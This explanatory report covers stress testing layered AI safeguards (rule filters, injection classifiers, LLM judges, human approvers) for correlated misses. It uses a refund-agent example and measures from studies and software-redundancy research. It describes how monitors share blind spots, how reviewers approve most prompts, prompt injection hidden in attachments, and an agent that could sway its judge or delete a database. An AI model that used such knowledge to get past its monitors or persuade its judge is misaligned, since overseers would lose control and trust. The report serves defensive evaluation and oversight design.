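# Stress testing AI safeguards for correlated failure: transfer tests, common-mode analysis and regulatory duties

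## Layers of checks on an AI system and the assumption behind them

Organisations that use AI systems usually place several checks around them. One check may screen the system's inputs, another its outputs, and a person may have to approve the riskiest actions. Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. No single check has to be perfect, because another can catch what it misses. That works only if the checks fail on different cases. If the same fraudulent request gets past all of them, five checks may protect little better than one. Stress testing for correlated failure uses experiments to estimate how often a given set of checks fails on the same cases.

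### Four checks around a refund agent

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent, a language model with access to software tools, to handle refunds. The agent can look up orders, issue payments and change records in the customer database. Yang (2026) notes in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that an agent with such access can delete a production database in a single call, so deployments commonly check each proposed action before it runs. The retailer uses four of these checks, called verification layers.

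A rule filter compares the proposed action with fixed patterns. It might block every refund above £500 and every command that deletes a database table. The rule layer in Yang's experiments checks the text of the action against 174 search patterns and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. A coded check takes microseconds, while a language model takes seconds, according to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026). The paper also gives an example of what rules cannot do, in which a firm may have to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement, and a coded rule would pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict.

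The retailer's classifier is a model trained to sort text into a few categories. Before the agent reads customers' emails and attachments, the classifier scores how likely they are to contain a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has planted to hijack the agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar check in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. That check scans files, web pages and other tool results, and adds a warning to the agent's input when something looks suspicious, but it cannot block an action by itself.

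An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether an input, output or action is acceptable. The retailer's judge receives the proposed refund, the customer's messages and the refund policy. In Yang's experiments, each judge received the type of action, the tool, the content and the parameters. It rated five dimensions of risk, then chose among the same four verdicts as the rule layer. Designers also choose what to withhold from the judge. Anthropic's judge in Claude Code, which the company calls a transcript classifier, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tools' results. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent could not persuade the judge to make a bad decision, and the tool results because they can contain hostile instructions.

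The human reviewer is the last check and sees a summary with the amount, the customer and the reason. How much the reviewer adds depends heavily on how often they are asked to approve something. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they get, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers had none of their own code at stake, so the 13.6% figure may well understate what a payments specialist would catch in a short queue of unusual refunds.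 The results are still a concern for a deployer whose last safeguard is a person approving requests all day.

These layers, in the order they run, make up the retailer's stack. The retailer is the deployer, the company that puts the system to use. The company that develops the underlying model is a provider, and so is a firm that sells the retailer its classifier. The distinction matters because a deployer often cannot inspect or change what it has bought. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, count the model's own safety training as a further layer. The provider controls that layer when the deployer rents the model over the internet, but the deployer controls it when running a model with publicly downloadable weights.

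### Misses and false alarms

A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases it stops, so neither rate depends on how common harmful cases are. Anthropic's judge missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from everyday use.

Escalations are hard to score because a judge that returns "review" has neither blocked the refund nor approved it. Yang scored these verdicts once as catches and once as misses, and the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. One judge had returned "review" on 47 of the 560 actions that called for a block. Yang had no data on what a human reviewer would have done next. If reviewers approve most of what reaches them, counting every escalation as a catch overstates how well the stack works.

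When each layer can stop an action alone, a fraudulent refund goes through only if every layer misses it, but a legitimate refund is blocked if any layer flags it. An extra layer can therefore only lower the joint miss rate or leave it unchanged, and it can only raise the number of honest customers the retailer turns away. Three layers that each raise false alarms on 2% of legitimate refunds, independently, would block about 5.9% of them. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate 4.9% for two filters, one on the input and one on the output, in a model with illustrative figures.

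Some designs instead block an action only if every layer flags it. Anthropic's judge, for example, has two stages, and the slower second stage examines only what the first has flagged. Adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses on the 52 dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. Calculating a joint rate therefore requires knowing which layers can block on their own.

### The multiplication argument

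The usual case for stacking layers is a short calculation. Suppose that the deployer knows each layer's miss rate, say 10%, and that a harmful case has to get past every layer in turn. Suppose also that the layers fail independently, which means that a miss by one layer makes a miss by the next neither likelier nor less likely. The rates then multiply:

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

where m₁ is the miss rate of the first layer, and so on. Of 10,000 fraudulent refunds, the first layer lets through 1,000, the second lets through 100 of those, and the third lets through 10. Two layers give a joint miss rate of 1%, and three give 0.1%.

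Published designs rely on the same arithmetic. Yang applies it to a rule layer that misses 13.4% of harmful actions and a judge that misses 10.5%. If their errors were independent, the pair would miss about 1.4%. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots with seven layers, estimates that an attack spread over several turns of conversation would get past the four relevant layers 0.045% of the time, compared with more than 90% for a single layer. The paper describes the 0.045% figure as an idealised best case, since three of those four layers rely on interpreting meaning and an attack that evades one may evade the others.

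The premise that miss rates are known is questionable because a layer has a different miss rate for each kind of attack, including 100% for attacks that never pass through it. In the model that Darapaneni and colleagues built, an injection that the user types directly gets past the model's own training 40% of the time, the input classifier 30% and the output filter 50%, which multiplies to 6% for all three layers. Instructions inside a retrieved document are harder to stop. The input classifier does not receive the document and barely helps, so the same three layers let 42% through. These figures are assumptions, but the mechanism exists in practice. In Claude Code, most actions never reach the judge because fixed rules allow read-only tools and edits inside the project folder without its review.

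A careful engineer can find gaps of that kind by drawing a diagram of the stack, but the diagram will not show whether the layers fail independently, and the rest of the argument depends on that. Suppose that two layers each miss 10% of fraudulent refunds, but that the second misses 60% of the cases the first has missed, because both struggle with the same well-forged receipts. The joint miss rate is then 6%, six times the 1% calculated by assuming independence. If both layers miss exactly the same cases, the joint rate is 10% and the second layer adds nothing. If they never miss the same case, the joint rate is zero. Each layer's own miss rate is 10% in all three scenarios, so a deployer that has only tested the layers separately, however thoroughly, does not know their joint miss rate.

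Safety engineers know this problem from older machines. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider two systems that each fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Multiplying the rates suggests that both will fail together at most once in 100 million demands. They call this argument simplistic because some situations are hard for any system to interpret, so even components with different designs may fail on them together. They also say that testing cannot feasibly validate independence, though a footnote concedes that it can support modest confidence in independence and detect signs that it is absent. On this view, a test required by regulators could expose layers that plainly fail together, but it could not certify the tiny joint failure rates calculated by multiplication.

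A barrier's independence is also separate from its quality. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider, points out that a barrier may be wholly independent of other barriers and still be too weak, or act too late, to reduce the risk enough. A highly reliable barrier may add little if it shares a dominant cause of failure with another. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it a key unanswered question whether the protection layers of AI agents fail independently enough for defence in depth to provide real assurance. Researchers have so far measured joint miss rates that differ widely between pairs of layers.

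### When more layers do not help

Each layer takes money and attention, and a deployer that splits a fixed budget among five layers may end up with five weak checks. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and target its weakest point, so a sufficiently capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. Each new component also makes the whole defence harder to reason about, and its interactions with the others give an attacker more to exploit.

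*Defense in Depth* (2019) models the trade-off between the number of defences and their quality. If each of n defences fails with probability p, the model gives the probability that all of them fail as fⁿ⁻¹ × pⁿ, where f is a dependence factor that equals 1 for independent defences and exceeds 1 for defences that tend to fail together. With p at 10%, three defences all fail 0.1% of the time if f is 1, and 0.9% of the time if f is 3. Greater dependence therefore makes adding defences a poorer substitute for improving them.

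Extra layers can also mislead the people who rely on them. *Entanglements*, an online essay about delegating work to AI systems, warns of teams that trust a system because it has many layers, even though those layers fail together. Such teams may also keep buying more checks of the same type when a different type would be a better use of the money.

A commenter on OscarD's post replied that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a very good first one has holes, not because they want to trade one strong barrier for several weak ones. OscarD answered that limited resources force a choice between one strong barrier and several weak ones anyway, which is fair, but the same post lists benefits that a single strong check cannot provide. Separate threats may need separate defences, a weak layer may delay an attacker or raise the alarm, and a second layer hedges against a flaw nobody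 has noticed in the first.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of a layer that is useful even without a claim that it is independent of the others. A nuclear plant has a control system for ordinary operation, a limitation system that intervenes when the plant drifts towards unsafe conditions, and a shutdown system built and checked to a much higher standard. The safety case relies on the shutdown system, but the limitation system almost certainly reduces how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown, which is disruptive and expensive.

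*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted faults into records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. A rule-based checker detected 71% of the faults, a majority of LLM judges detected 87%, and the two together detected 97%. Multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes the layers fail independently, predicts about 96% detection, so the combination did as well as predicted on these faults, which were not attacks aimed at the checks. The objections to layering are therefore strongest when layers duplicate one another, and a deployer can find out whether they do only by testing them together.

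### A duty to test the stack

A regulator could make that joint test compulsory. The deployer would try attacks that beat one layer on the others. It would measure how often the layers miss the same cases, both in normal operation and in degraded conditions such as an outage or an overload, and identify the components they share. It would also analyse cascades, in which the failure of one layer makes the next more likely to fail. The deployer would report the results to the regulator and would have to repair the stack if they crossed a set threshold.

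Stress testing AI safeguards for correlated failure is a proposal assembled from existing practice and research, and no single enacted rule appears to require all of it. The nearest thing to a draft is *Regulatory Approaches*, on the website that hosts *Entanglements*, which lists stress testing as one of six options for regulators. The option includes transfer tests, measurement of correlation in degraded conditions, cascade analysis and a search for common-mode failures, followed by reporting, thresholds and remediation. According to *About This Site*, Ozzie Gooen wrote the material with substantial help from the language model Claude, domain experts have not reviewed most of it extensively, and its numbers are illustrative. The draft therefore has little authority of its own. Its components have a firmer basis in the rules of older industries and in recent experiments on AI safeguards,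 and some AI laws contain related duties. *Regulatory Approaches* advises regulators to start with a lighter duty, the disclosure of dependence on AI providers. It says stress testing has the advantage of focusing on outcomes without prescribing a design, but that the tests require sophisticated skills, deployers may tune their systems to the test scenarios, and thresholds are technically difficult to set.

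## What correlated failure is and how to measure it

Safeguard layers have correlated failures when they miss the same harmful cases more often than their individual miss rates would predict if they were independent. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, barriers are not independent just because they are separate devices. Independence also requires that the failure of one does not substantially raise the probability that another will fail when needed. Two layers with different designs and vendors can therefore still be strongly correlated. A deployer can measure the correlation by running the same harmful cases through both layers and counting the cases each one misses and the cases both miss.

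### The joint-miss identity

Suppose the retailer tests two of its layers with 100 fraudulent refunds. Each layer misses 10, and 5 of these are the same. The refunds then fall into four groups: both layers miss 5, only the first misses 5, only the second misses 5, and both catch 85. If the layers failed independently, multiplying their miss rates would give one expected joint miss, so the pair lets through five times as many frauds as independence would predict.

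For any two layers tested on the same cases, the joint miss rate is exactly

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + phi × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the layers' separate miss rates. The first term is the familiar multiplication, and the second corrects it for dependence. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two layers' results, with each case recorded as 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. It is zero if the layers miss independently, positive if their misses coincide more often than chance would produce, and negative if they coincide less often. The square root measures how much the two layers' results vary from case to case. It is largest when both layers miss half the cases, and zero when either misses all of them or none.

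In the example, the square root is 0.09. The observed joint miss rate of 0.05 exceeds the predicted 0.01 by 0.04, so phi is 0.04 divided by 0.09, or about 0.44. Phi would be the same whether the layers shared a faulty component or the five refunds were hard for any check to recognise.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies the identity to defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. They point out that the identity holds for two layers that judge the same input in parallel. Deployed layers, however, run in sequence, so a layer that rewrites a prompt changes what the next one receives.

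Whether correlation does harm depends on how the verdicts combine. In the retailer's stack, any layer can block a refund, so overlapping misses let more fraud through. If a block required both layers to flag the refund, independent layers would let 19 of the 100 frauds through and the overlapping pair 15. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) proves the general result that positive dependence helps a chain that fails when any step fails, and hurts a redundant system that fails only when all its parts do. A deployer reporting a correlation therefore has to report the blocking rule as well.

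### Measures for a pair of layers

The simplest summary is the observed joint miss rate divided by the predicted one, which gives 5 in the example. It shows how far off the multiplication was, and managers can understand it without statistics. Its weakness is that its maximum depends on the miss rates. Two layers cannot jointly miss more cases than the better one misses alone, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the higher miss rate. If each layer misses half of all cases, the maximum is 2, reached when their misses coincide completely. A ratio of 2 indicates almost no overlap if each layer misses only 1%, because the maximum is then 100.

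Phi has a ceiling of its own. It can reach 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. Otherwise, with m₁ as the lower rate, the highest possible value is

maximum phi = √(m₁(1 − m₂) / (m₂(1 − m₁)))

Suppose the first layer misses 10% of frauds, and the second misses 50%, including every one that the first misses. The second layer then catches nothing that the first misses, yet phi is only 0.33, the highest value possible with these miss rates. Yang therefore reports phi both raw and as a fraction of its maximum, and in this example the fraction is 1.

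Accounting for phi's ceiling can reverse a comparison. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had pairs of AI agents work through 6,000 tasks in each of several conditions and recorded when both failed. Phi was 0.75 for two different models from one vendor and 0.82 for models from two vendors, which would suggest that changing vendor made the failures more alike. But the same-vendor models failed at different rates, 51% and 39%, which lowered that pair's ceiling. Dividing each phi by its ceiling reverses the order, giving about 0.94 for the same-vendor pair and 0.84 for the two-vendor pair.

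Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer to compare conditions by the odds ratio, and the two pairs' odds ratios did not differ significantly. The odds ratio divides the odds that the second layer misses a case the first missed by the odds that it misses a case the first caught. In the refund example those odds are 5 to 5 and 5 to 85, giving an odds ratio of 17. Unequal miss rates do not cap the odds ratio, so it is better for testing whether replacing a model reduced the dependence. It is a poor headline figure, though, because it becomes infinite when the second layer misses everything the first misses, and it does not measure how many frauds get through.

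Yang's own measure, multiplication-equivalent layers, is the number of independent layers that would produce the joint miss rate observed:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, the single rate that would give the same product if every layer had it. The formula uses logarithms because the miss rates of independent layers multiply. In the example, one layer alone would let through 10% and two independent layers would let through 1%, but the retailer's pair lets through 5%. Since ln(0.05)/ln(0.10) is about 1.3, the pair gives the protection of about 1.3 independent layers.

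Complete overlap gives one equivalent layer when the miss rates are equal, and more than one when they differ, because the average g is then worse than the better layer's miss rate. This value under complete overlap is the floor, and it equals the logarithm of the lowest miss rate divided by ln(g). For layers that miss 10% and 50%, the floor is 1.54, so a second layer that catches nothing the first misses appears to add half a layer. Yang reports the floor next to every result, along with the result's position between the floor and full independence, which is 0.3 of the way for the example pair. If a test produces no joint misses, the formula is undefined, and the deployer can state only a lower bound on the number of equivalent layers.

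Researchers who compare language models often use chance-adjusted agreement on mistakes. Its starting point is that accurate models agree a great deal without having anything in common. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out. An established measure, error consistency, subtracts this expected agreement:

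error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two layers agree here when both are right or both are wrong. The example layers agree on 90 refunds, and independent layers would be expected to agree on 82, so their error consistency is 0.08 divided by 0.18, or 0.44. This equals phi because the two miss rates are the same. When the rates differ, error consistency also understates overlap. The layers that miss 10% and 50% score only 0.20, although the second misses everything the first does.

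Goel and colleagues object that error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident each model was. Their replacement, CAPA, uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. This improves comparisons between models on multiple-choice questions. It matters less for a stack, where a fraudulent refund that both layers allow is paid whether or not they were equally confident. When each layer only chooses between stopping and allowing, without giving probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

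Reliability engineers also use the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Estimating it requires some knowledge of what caused the failures, whereas a deployer can calculate all the measures above from a table of hits and misses.

### Three or more layers

Pairwise figures do not determine how often three layers fail together. Suppose the retailer adds a third layer that also misses 10 of the 100 frauds and shares 5 misses with each of the other two. Every pair now has a phi of 0.44. All three layers might miss the same 5 frauds, or each pair might share a different 5, in which case no fraud gets past all three. The joint miss rate can be anything from 0% to 5%, and no pairwise statistic can narrow that range. Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same point about a system that needs two of three agents to succeed. A regulator that wants the joint miss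 rate of a whole stack has to require a count of the cases that got past every layer.

A common summary for larger groups is the effective number of voters,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × rho)

where n is the number of judges and rho is the average correlation between their errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, derive it from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent judgements divides the variance by n. Correlation multiplies what is left by 1 + (n − 1) × rho, and the effective number is how many independent judgements would leave the same variance. As n grows, it approaches 1/rho and stops. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of judges is worth more than two independent ones.

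Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a panel of nine language models. The average phi was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. With the same average correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6. Kohli chose phi over chance-adjusted agreement because chance-adjusted agreement mixes dependence with how common errors are. Phi only partly avoids this problem, since its maximum value also depends on the error rates.

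The effective number describes the error of an average or a vote, so it does not fit a stack in which any layer can block. For the retailer's three layers, it is about 1.6 whether all three miss the same 5 frauds or at least one layer catches every fraud. It is suitable when a deployer has several LLM judges vote on one verdict and treats the panel as a single layer.

The effective number of judges in a panel depends on what the count is supposed to match. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared 32 models with large groups of people who had labelled the same sentences. Across three tasks, the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people when measured by how accurately it reproduced the split of human opinion, but 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by the diversity of its errors. A rule that required deployers to report "the effective number of judges" without naming a formula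 and a target would let them choose the higher figure.

### Independence is not competence

All these statistics describe how misses overlap, but a deployer also needs to know how many misses there are. A second layer can look better than another on overlap and worse on the number of misses. The table shows the pairwise measures for five invented second layers, each paired with a first layer that misses 10% of frauds.

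| Second layer | Its miss rate | Joint miss rate | Observed ÷ predicted | Phi (ceiling) | Equivalent layers (floor) | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the first, with half its misses shared | 10% | 5% | 5 | 0.44 (1.00) | 1.30 (1.00) | 0.44 |
| Misses everything the first misses, and more | 50% | 10% | 2 | 0.33 (0.33) | 1.54 (1.54) | 0.20 |
| Weak but independent | 60% | 6% | 1 | 0 (0.27) | 2.00 (1.64) | 0 |
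| Never fires | 100% | 10% | 1 | undefined | 2.00 (2.00) | 0 |
| Blocks almost everything; the first also misses its few misses | 1% | 1% | 10 | 0.30 (0.30) | 1.33 (1.33) | 0.17 |

The pair with the lowest joint miss rate has the highest ratio of observed to predicted misses. A filter that never flags anything scores as a perfectly independent second layer on three of the measures. Only the floor shows that this filter adds no protection, because the floor and the score are both 2.

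Yang tested a real filter that came close to this, a blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. Paired with an LLM judge, it scored 1.91 to 1.97 equivalent layers, which looks like almost full independence, but the floors for those pairs were already 1.83 to 1.88. The blocklist's phi with the judges was 0.20 to 0.63 of its ceiling, which overlaps the range for pairs of judges.

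Layers can also be nearly independent but weak. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports results for pairs of monitors on 344 requests that should have been flagged. One pair let through 190 requests (55%), almost exactly the 192 that the multiplication argument predicts. Another pair was safer, letting through 163, even though its misses overlapped more than the 149 expected under independence. In Yang's data, too, the rule layer missed 53% of dangerous actions in a field its rules did not cover. Even if such a layer is fully independent of its partner, it will let through about half of what the partner misses.

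A safeguard that blocks almost every attack can make phi misleadingly low. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 attack prompts against a model protected by one safeguard at a time. A guard model trained to recognise harmful requests blocked 786 of the prompts. Every attack that succeeded despite the guard also succeeded against the unprotected model. Phi between the two sets of results was still only 0.071, which suggests near independence, because that is the highest value possible when 1.4% of attacks succeed with the guard and 73.5% succeed without it.

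A layer that refuses every refund brings the joint miss rate to zero but is useless, so a deployer has to report false alarms as well as misses. It is better for layers' false alarms to overlap, because two layers that turn away the same honest customer do no more harm than one. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of seven safeguards when each was tested alone, compared with the 81 expected if refusals were independent. When the safeguards ran together, they refused 83, because some changed what others received.

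A second layer can still be useful when its failures are positively correlated with the first layer's. Its benefit is the share of the first layer's misses that it catches. In the running example it catches 5 of 10, which halves the retailer's fraud losses if the refunds are of similar size. It would be expected to catch 9 of 10 if the layers failed independently, but 5 is still more than the 4 of 10 caught by the weak independent layer in the table.

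For panels too, the effective number of votes is not enough to determine whether the extra judges are worth their cost. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 judge configurations with an effective number of about 2.6 votes, and the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Kohli's nine judges had a similar effective number but did no better than their best member, or only marginally better.

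### What counts as a miss

These figures are meaningful only once the deployer has defined a miss, starting with which cases belong in the test. Yang measured misses only on actions that called for a block, and false alarms only on acceptable actions. Mixing the two kinds of action distorts the results. If the retailer adds 900 honest refunds that both layers correctly allow, each layer's miss rate falls from 10% to 1% and the joint miss rate from 5% to 0.5%. The ratio of observed to predicted joint misses rises from 5 to 50, although neither layer has changed.

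The test also needs a definition of a miss. Two of the safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study blocked none of the 800 attack prompts. If a miss means letting a prompt through, both safeguards missed every time and phi is undefined. If a miss means the attack succeeded, phi between them is exactly 1, because both left the model's answers unchanged. Neither result is evidence of a shared blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the same prompts against the unprotected model, which shows whether a safeguard has any effect.

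The joint miss rate also depends on thresholds, since most classifiers miss less when allowed to raise more false alarms. The pair of monitors that let through 190 of 344 requests had its combined false alarm rate held to 1%. When each monitor was set to a 1% false alarm rate separately, the combined rate was 1.8% and the pair let through only 118. A deployer could improve its joint miss rate by quietly accepting more false alarms, so a comparison between stacks is fair only at the same combined false alarm rate.

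The hardest choice is how to count escalations to a human. One judge in Yang's study often answered "review". When those answers counted as catches, it looked like the most accurate and least correlated judge, missing 1.4% of dangerous actions and having a phi between 0.15 and 0.25 with the other judges. When they counted as misses, it was typical of the panel, missing 9.8% and having a phi of at least 0.33.

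Suppose that, in the running example, the second layer had sent a human reviewer 4 of the 5 frauds that both layers failed to stop. Counting those 4 as catches lowers the second layer's misses from 10 to 6 and the joint misses from 5 to 1. Phi falls from 0.44 to about 0.06, and the number of equivalent layers rises from 1.3 to 1.8. If the reviewer then approves all 4 refunds, the retailer still pays out on 5 frauds.

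Yang recommends reporting every result under both definitions and considers it appropriate to count escalations as catches where a human review layer exists. But reviewers may approve most of what reaches them, so it would be safer to treat the reviewer as a separate layer and record their decision on each escalated case. Until the deployer has those records, counting escalations as misses is more cautious.

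## Common-mode failure: shared causes and how to find them

A deployer that has counted its joint misses knows how often its layers fail together, but it still has to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. In a common-mode failure, layers fail together in the same way because of something they share. Layers that share nothing can also miss the same case because it is hard.

Suppose the retailer's classifier and LLM judge both let through the same fraudulent refund. A component they share may have broken. For example, if a single tool extracts the text of customers' attachments for both layers and cuts off long files, neither layer receives the instructions hidden on page 40. Alternatively, both layers may work as designed but have the same blind spot. Their developers may have trained them on similar text with few forged courier receipts, so both treat such receipts as ordinary.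 Or the forgery may be so good that nobody could detect it from the receipt alone.

The retailer can repair the broken tool or give each layer its own. It needs a layer with different training or a different method to cover a blind spot. None of these measures helps with the perfect forgery, because only outside information, such as the courier's own records, would expose it. A deployer that mistakes this kind of difficulty for a blind spot may pay for a second vendor's model that doesn't help.

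### How hard cases make separate layers fail together

Software engineers worked out much of this theory in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. The idea came from hardware, where duplicate parts improve reliability because they wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy does not automatically improve reliability in software, because software fails through faults in its design.

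In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained how versions could fail together even if their authors never communicated. Their model gives every input a difficulty, which is the probability that a version will fail on it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the model to AI systems that write, defend and test software. For two safeguard layers, let a(x) be the probability that the first misses case x, and b(x) the probability that the second does. If one layer's result on a given case does not affect the other's, then

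joint miss rate = average of a(x) × average of b(x) + covariance of a(x) and b(x)

The two averages are the layers' ordinary miss rates, and the covariance equals the phi term in the joint-miss identity. The covariance is positive when cases that are unusually hard for one layer tend to be unusually hard for the other.

Suppose half of the retailer's fraudulent refunds rely on a forged receipt and half on a false story. Two layers each miss 19% of the forged receipts and 1% of the false stories, so each misses 10% of the fraud overall. Multiplying their miss rates gives an expected joint miss rate of 1%, but the true rate is the average of 0.19² and 0.01², or 1.81%. The extra 0.81 percentage points are the covariance, which arises even though the layers share no component and fail independently within each type of fraud.

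Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that teams produce by deliberately different methods. The covariance can then be negative, which makes joint misses rarer than independence predicts. If the retailer replaces its second layer with one that misses 1% of the forged receipts and 19% of the false stories, each layer still misses 10% of frauds. The joint miss rate falls to 0.19 × 0.01, or 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% that independence predicts. But the theory shows only that such pairs are possible, so the deployer has to measure whether two particular methods have opposite weaknesses.

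### Experiments with separately written programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the independence assumption directly. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each worked from the same specification to write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted only programs that passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

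The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if programs with their individual failure rates had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so one university's teaching could not explain them.

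Some mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that this is also true at 180 degrees. About half of all the faults affected at least two programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that compilers and tests remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If the second explanation also holds for AI safeguards, a deployer that tests and repairs each layer separately may be left mainly with the misses its layers share.

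In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 entry tests and went on to 1,000,000 random tests. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, 3.7 times the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently.

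Using different agent software helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent software (65%) and 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent software (55%). The most common mistake was geometric. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The experiment cannot show whether the geometry is hard for any programmer or the models share a gap in their training.

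Ron and colleagues also tested whether voting helped. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups of three, and the share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%. One program accounts for more than half of the single-program mean, because it failed 10,469 times. Without it, the other 47 programs average about 173 failures, so the improvement from voting looks smaller. Voting removed almost all the rare errors but not the common one. The groups that still failed averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three members make.

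A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), gave a similar result. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. For five programs from a single model, the figure was only 24%. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or prompt. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Nogueira and colleagues excluded very easy and very hard problems, so the percentages do not describe programming in general.

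Their data also give a reason not to choose layers for diversity alone. Groups of five programs from one model gave fully correct results more often than mixed groups, 0.94 against 0.91, although they gained less from voting. The strongest models passed the entry tests most often, so they may have supplied more of the single-model groups.

In both 2026 experiments, failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent, but combining different programs still helped. A stack in which any layer can block a case should benefit more than a majority vote does, because only one layer has to avoid the common mistake.

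### The beta factor and the common-shock formula

The beta factor, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975, treats a common cause as an event that disables every component in a group:

beta = rate of group-wide failures / total failure rate of one component

The beta factor is still the default in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same idea to AI reviewers. In their common-shock model, there is a probability g that something the reviewers share makes all of them miss a case. Otherwise each misses it independently with probability q. For k layers,

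escape probability = g + (1 − g) × qᵏ

Suppose g is 2% and q is 10%. One layer then misses 11.8% of harmful cases. The table compares the formula's results with those of multiplication.

| Number of layers | Escape probability | Multiplication predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 2.98% | 1.39% |
| 3 | 2.10% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 2.00% | 0.002% |

Adding layers cannot bring the escape probability below 2%, so the deployer would do better to reduce g. If g is halved to 1%, the escape probability with two layers is 1.99%, which is lower than any number of layers can achieve when g is 2%. A correlation test could easily understate the problem, because phi between any two of these layers is only about 0.15.

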